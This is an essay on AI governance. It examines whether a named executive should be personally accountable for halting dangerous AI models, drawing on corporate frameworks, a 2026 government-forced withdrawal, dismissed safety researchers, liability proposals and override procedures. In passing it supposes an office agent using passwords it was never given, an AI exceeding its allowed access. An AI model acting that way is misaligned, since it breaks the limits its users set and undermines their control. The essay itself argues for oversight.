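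Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. When it has a clear lead, the delay lasts until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. When all its competitors at that level of capability have strong protections, the delay lasts until Anthropic matches them. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses. But no rule requires a halt outside those two situations, so an officer who wants one must persuade the chief executive.

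Anthropic's argument about competitors also applies better to a long pause in training than to a two-day suspension of one malfunctioning agent. The long pause could let a less careful rival overtake the company. The suspension would set Anthropic back far less, and leaving the agent on would not make rivals safer. The officer's listed duties do not distinguish these cases or expressly mention withdrawing a model already in use.

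No AI law imposes a personal penalty on an officer who neglects these duties. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic handles its obligations under SB 53 in separate documents. Even a breach of those obligations would lead to a fine for the company, not the officer.

### Other developers

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Anthropic had a dedicated executive risk officer, and eight of the twelve scored zero on that criterion. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who made them. The scores are based on the written frameworks rather than the developers' conduct, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite of its framework.

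OpenAI relied instead on a committee, its Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the evidence on a model and made recommendations. The company's leaders could decide without the group, but a board committee could review their decision and the board could reverse it. Naver, a South Korean company, gave the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee, and Microsoft delegated it to specific senior executives. Nvidia had teams with the authority to intervene and committed to regular safety drills.

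Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for describing how the company would decide whether to go ahead with a model. Yet Stelling and colleagues found that the wording often gave companies discretion over important steps such as pausing, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Such a framework might not have told the product head and the safety head in the invented case which of them was in charge.

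### A halt from outside and three dismissals

The US government forced the most prominent withdrawal of AI models in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order issued in June had called for a voluntary system of early government access to new models and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

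Anthropic had already deployed both models, so its chief executive and named officer had presumably judged the risks acceptable. Whoever was right about those risks, a frontier developer withdrew its best products and restored them within three weeks, so executives can no longer plausibly argue that such a halt is impossible. The episode also showed that officials can act without a named executive's cooperation, at least when they know about a model and have a suitable legal tool. Executives might respond by leaving difficult halts to the government, as the incentive model predicts.

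In the second event, on 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". A named executive would need warnings from people in such roles. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged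 open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. A company needs to protect confidential information, and a researcher can break a sensible rule while raising a sound concern. None of the three is known to have had the power to halt a model. But whatever the reasons for the dismissals, colleagues who saw them may now hesitate to share worrying results, and the executive accountable for stopping a system would then hear about fewer of them.

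Current law unevenly protects people who report dangers from AI. SB 53 covers staff who tell regulators or their employer about dangers from a catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports, and lawmakers removed contractors from its protection before it passed. New York left whistleblower protection out of its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

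### Proposals to make executives liable

Several proposals besides Tsetis's, described earlier, would give AI executives personal duties or liability. They differ mainly in what an executive would have to do wrong to be held responsible.

An early version of SB 1047 would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, removed that provision in August 2024 after the industry objected. Like a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, the provision would have punished a false statement but not a failure to stop a model.

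Senator Elizabeth Warren's Corporate Executive Accountability Act, introduced in 2019, would have applied to any company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, not only AI developers. Executives could have gone to prison for up to a year, or three years for a repeat offence, if they negligently allowed certain violations. These included civil violations that affected the health, safety, finances or personal data of 1% of the population of the country or of any state. Congress did not pass it. The negligence standard would have covered an executive who failed to look for problems, but only after the company had broken another law and harmed many people.

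Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, considered whether the law should punish AI systems themselves and preferred more modest changes. They suggested new crimes of negligence in designing, testing or operating AI, and possible criminal penalties for designated individuals who fail to carry out statutory duties. The second proposal comes closest to a named-executive regime, since the law could make halting a system one of those duties.

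Lord Holmes of Richmond's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025, would require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to designate an AI officer responsible for its safe and ethical use. The bill has not become law. As drafted, it sets no specific personal penalty for the officer and does not expressly empower them to stop an AI system.

### Who ends up taking the blame

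Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives the best-known reason to worry about blaming an individual when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

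A later case in Arizona fits much of this description. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but she did not decide how Uber's software would respond to a pedestrian or whether a second person should sit in the car.

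A named-executive regime can counter this tendency by moving liability up to someone who controls budgets, staffing and release dates. It makes the problem worse if the company gives the title to someone without that control. The defence of powerlessness in *Park* is useful here because investigators must ask who could actually have stopped the system. A regulator could also test this beforehand by asking an officer to suspend a product in a drill and checking whether the officer needs anyone else's permission.

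### Too many halts

In the incentive model, too large a penalty for missed halts can lead an executive to stop a safe AI system that hospitals, banks and software companies may all depend on. A law that protects people who halt a system should therefore not also impose ruinous penalties on them for failing to halt one.

Smaller halts would help as well. The developer of the office agent could remove its access to passwords but still let it draft letters, or suspend it only for the customers in the flagged sessions. The executive could then act on weak evidence without disrupting several thousand businesses. If a model is so tightly integrated into its customers' work that no partial halt is possible, the developer should have to establish that before release, when the integration is easiest to change.

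### Executives in another country

Many countries will depend on models whose developers have no senior staff there. The AI Act requires a general-purpose AI provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative must resign and inform the authorities if it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations. Officials therefore have someone to contact, but the representative probably cannot switch off a model in California.

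Threatening a local representative can also backfire. In August 2024, the social network X closed its office in Brazil, saying that a Supreme Court judge had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The judge then blocked the site nationwide. X appointed a representative again in September, and service resumed in October after the company complied with the court's orders and paid its fines. Losing its Brazilian users seems to have influenced X more than the threat to arrest its representative.

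A country could therefore require any developer that wants access to its market to name an executive who can suspend the service there and who accepts the jurisdiction of its courts. This works best for large markets, since a developer might leave a small one rather than comply. The requirement does not help once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run a copy. An executive can effectively stop such a model only before publication.

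### Developer, host and customer

One officer at the developer cannot control everything that happens to a model. The cloud host controls the computers, and the customer decides which passwords and databases an agent can use. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point to nuclear power, where an operator stays liable for harm caused by third parties if its security was inadequate. They argue that AI companies should similarly stay responsible for downstream harm from their systems, even when others misuse them. Under New York's amended law, by contrast, a developer can try to pass responsibility to somebody else.

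The nuclear comparison concerns companies, but it can also apply to individuals if each is accountable for a switch they control. The developer's officer would be accountable for the model on the developer's own service, the host's officer for the computers, and the customer's officer for the agent's access to the customer's systems. The developer's officer would also have to warn the other two promptly, since the developer is usually the first to see a pattern across customers.

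Cybersecurity law already applies to the managers of some hosts. Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, compares the British bill with the EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers cloud providers and data centres. NIS2 makes a company's management body directly responsible for cybersecurity and requires its members to have training. The British bill would bring data centres under regulation, with fines of up to £100,000 a day for ignoring a regulator's directions, but it creates no explicit liability for directors. Neither the directive nor the bill assigns the decision to stop hosting a dangerous model to one manager, and making the whole board responsible may create the problem with collective decisions that the Banking Commission described.

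### When there are only minutes

Some failures, like Knight Capital's, do great harm before anyone can reach the officer, and nobody could reasonably blame an executive for failing to decide in 90 seconds. A regime can still hold that person responsible for setting up and testing automatic triggers and a manual switch.

A trigger for pausing a system can also rest on less certain evidence than one for ending a product. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it gave sensible reasons for moving away from fixed tests of what its models can do. Tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests changed often. Those reasons are weaker for signs of trouble in a running system. Even without a complete theory of AI risk, a company can decide that an agent using passwords it was never given should lose access to them until a person has looked at the logs.

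Someone also has to be available to judge whether a halt is needed. New York already requires developers to name second and third contacts for official enquiries, and a law could require the same for halt decisions, with one of the three on duty at all times. A deputy on duty would need the officer's full authority. If the deputy had to call the officer before acting, the decision would still depend on one person, who might be unreachable.

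### Protecting a halt and recording an override

European data protection law gives a company's data protection officer some independence. The officer must report directly to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. However, the officer only advises and cannot order the company to stop using data. By contrast, under the international convention on safety at sea, a ship's owner may not prevent the master from taking any decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety.

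An AI law could forbid a developer from punishing an officer who halts a system in good faith, even if the halt proves unnecessary. Good faith should mean that the officer honestly suspected a danger and had some evidence for it. An officer who halted a rival colleague's product out of spite would not qualify. The protection would also have to cover an engineer who starts a temporary pause.

Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because companies rarely admit to dismissing someone for stopping a system. The dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult it is for outsiders to establish why someone was dismissed, even when both sides speak publicly. It is more practical to require someone else's consent before the dismissal. EU banking law does this for the head of a bank's risk function, whom the bank cannot remove without approval from the board in its supervisory role. Anthropic could adopt the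 same rule by giving its board or the Trust a veto over the officer's dismissal.

Sometimes a chief executive will have good reasons to overrule the officer, for example if the officer has misread the logs. The British civil service has a well-tested procedure for overruling an official. The most senior official in each government department is personally accountable to Parliament for its spending. If the official considers a minister's spending proposal improper or poor value, the official can ask the minister for a written direction. The minister then takes responsibility for the decision, and the government normally publishes the exchange.

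In 2015, Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, asked for a ministerial direction because he doubted that a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company was good value. Two ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed that August, within days of receiving the money. The procedure did not prevent the payment, but it made clear who had objected and who had insisted.

Before restarting an AI system that the officer had halted, the chief executive would have to sign a short statement giving the officer's reasons for the halt and the reasons for rejecting them. Liability for anything that followed would pass from the officer to the chief executive, and a copy of the statement would go to the regulator the same day. The system should stay off until the statement is signed, because otherwise the chief executive could overrule the officer by delaying it.
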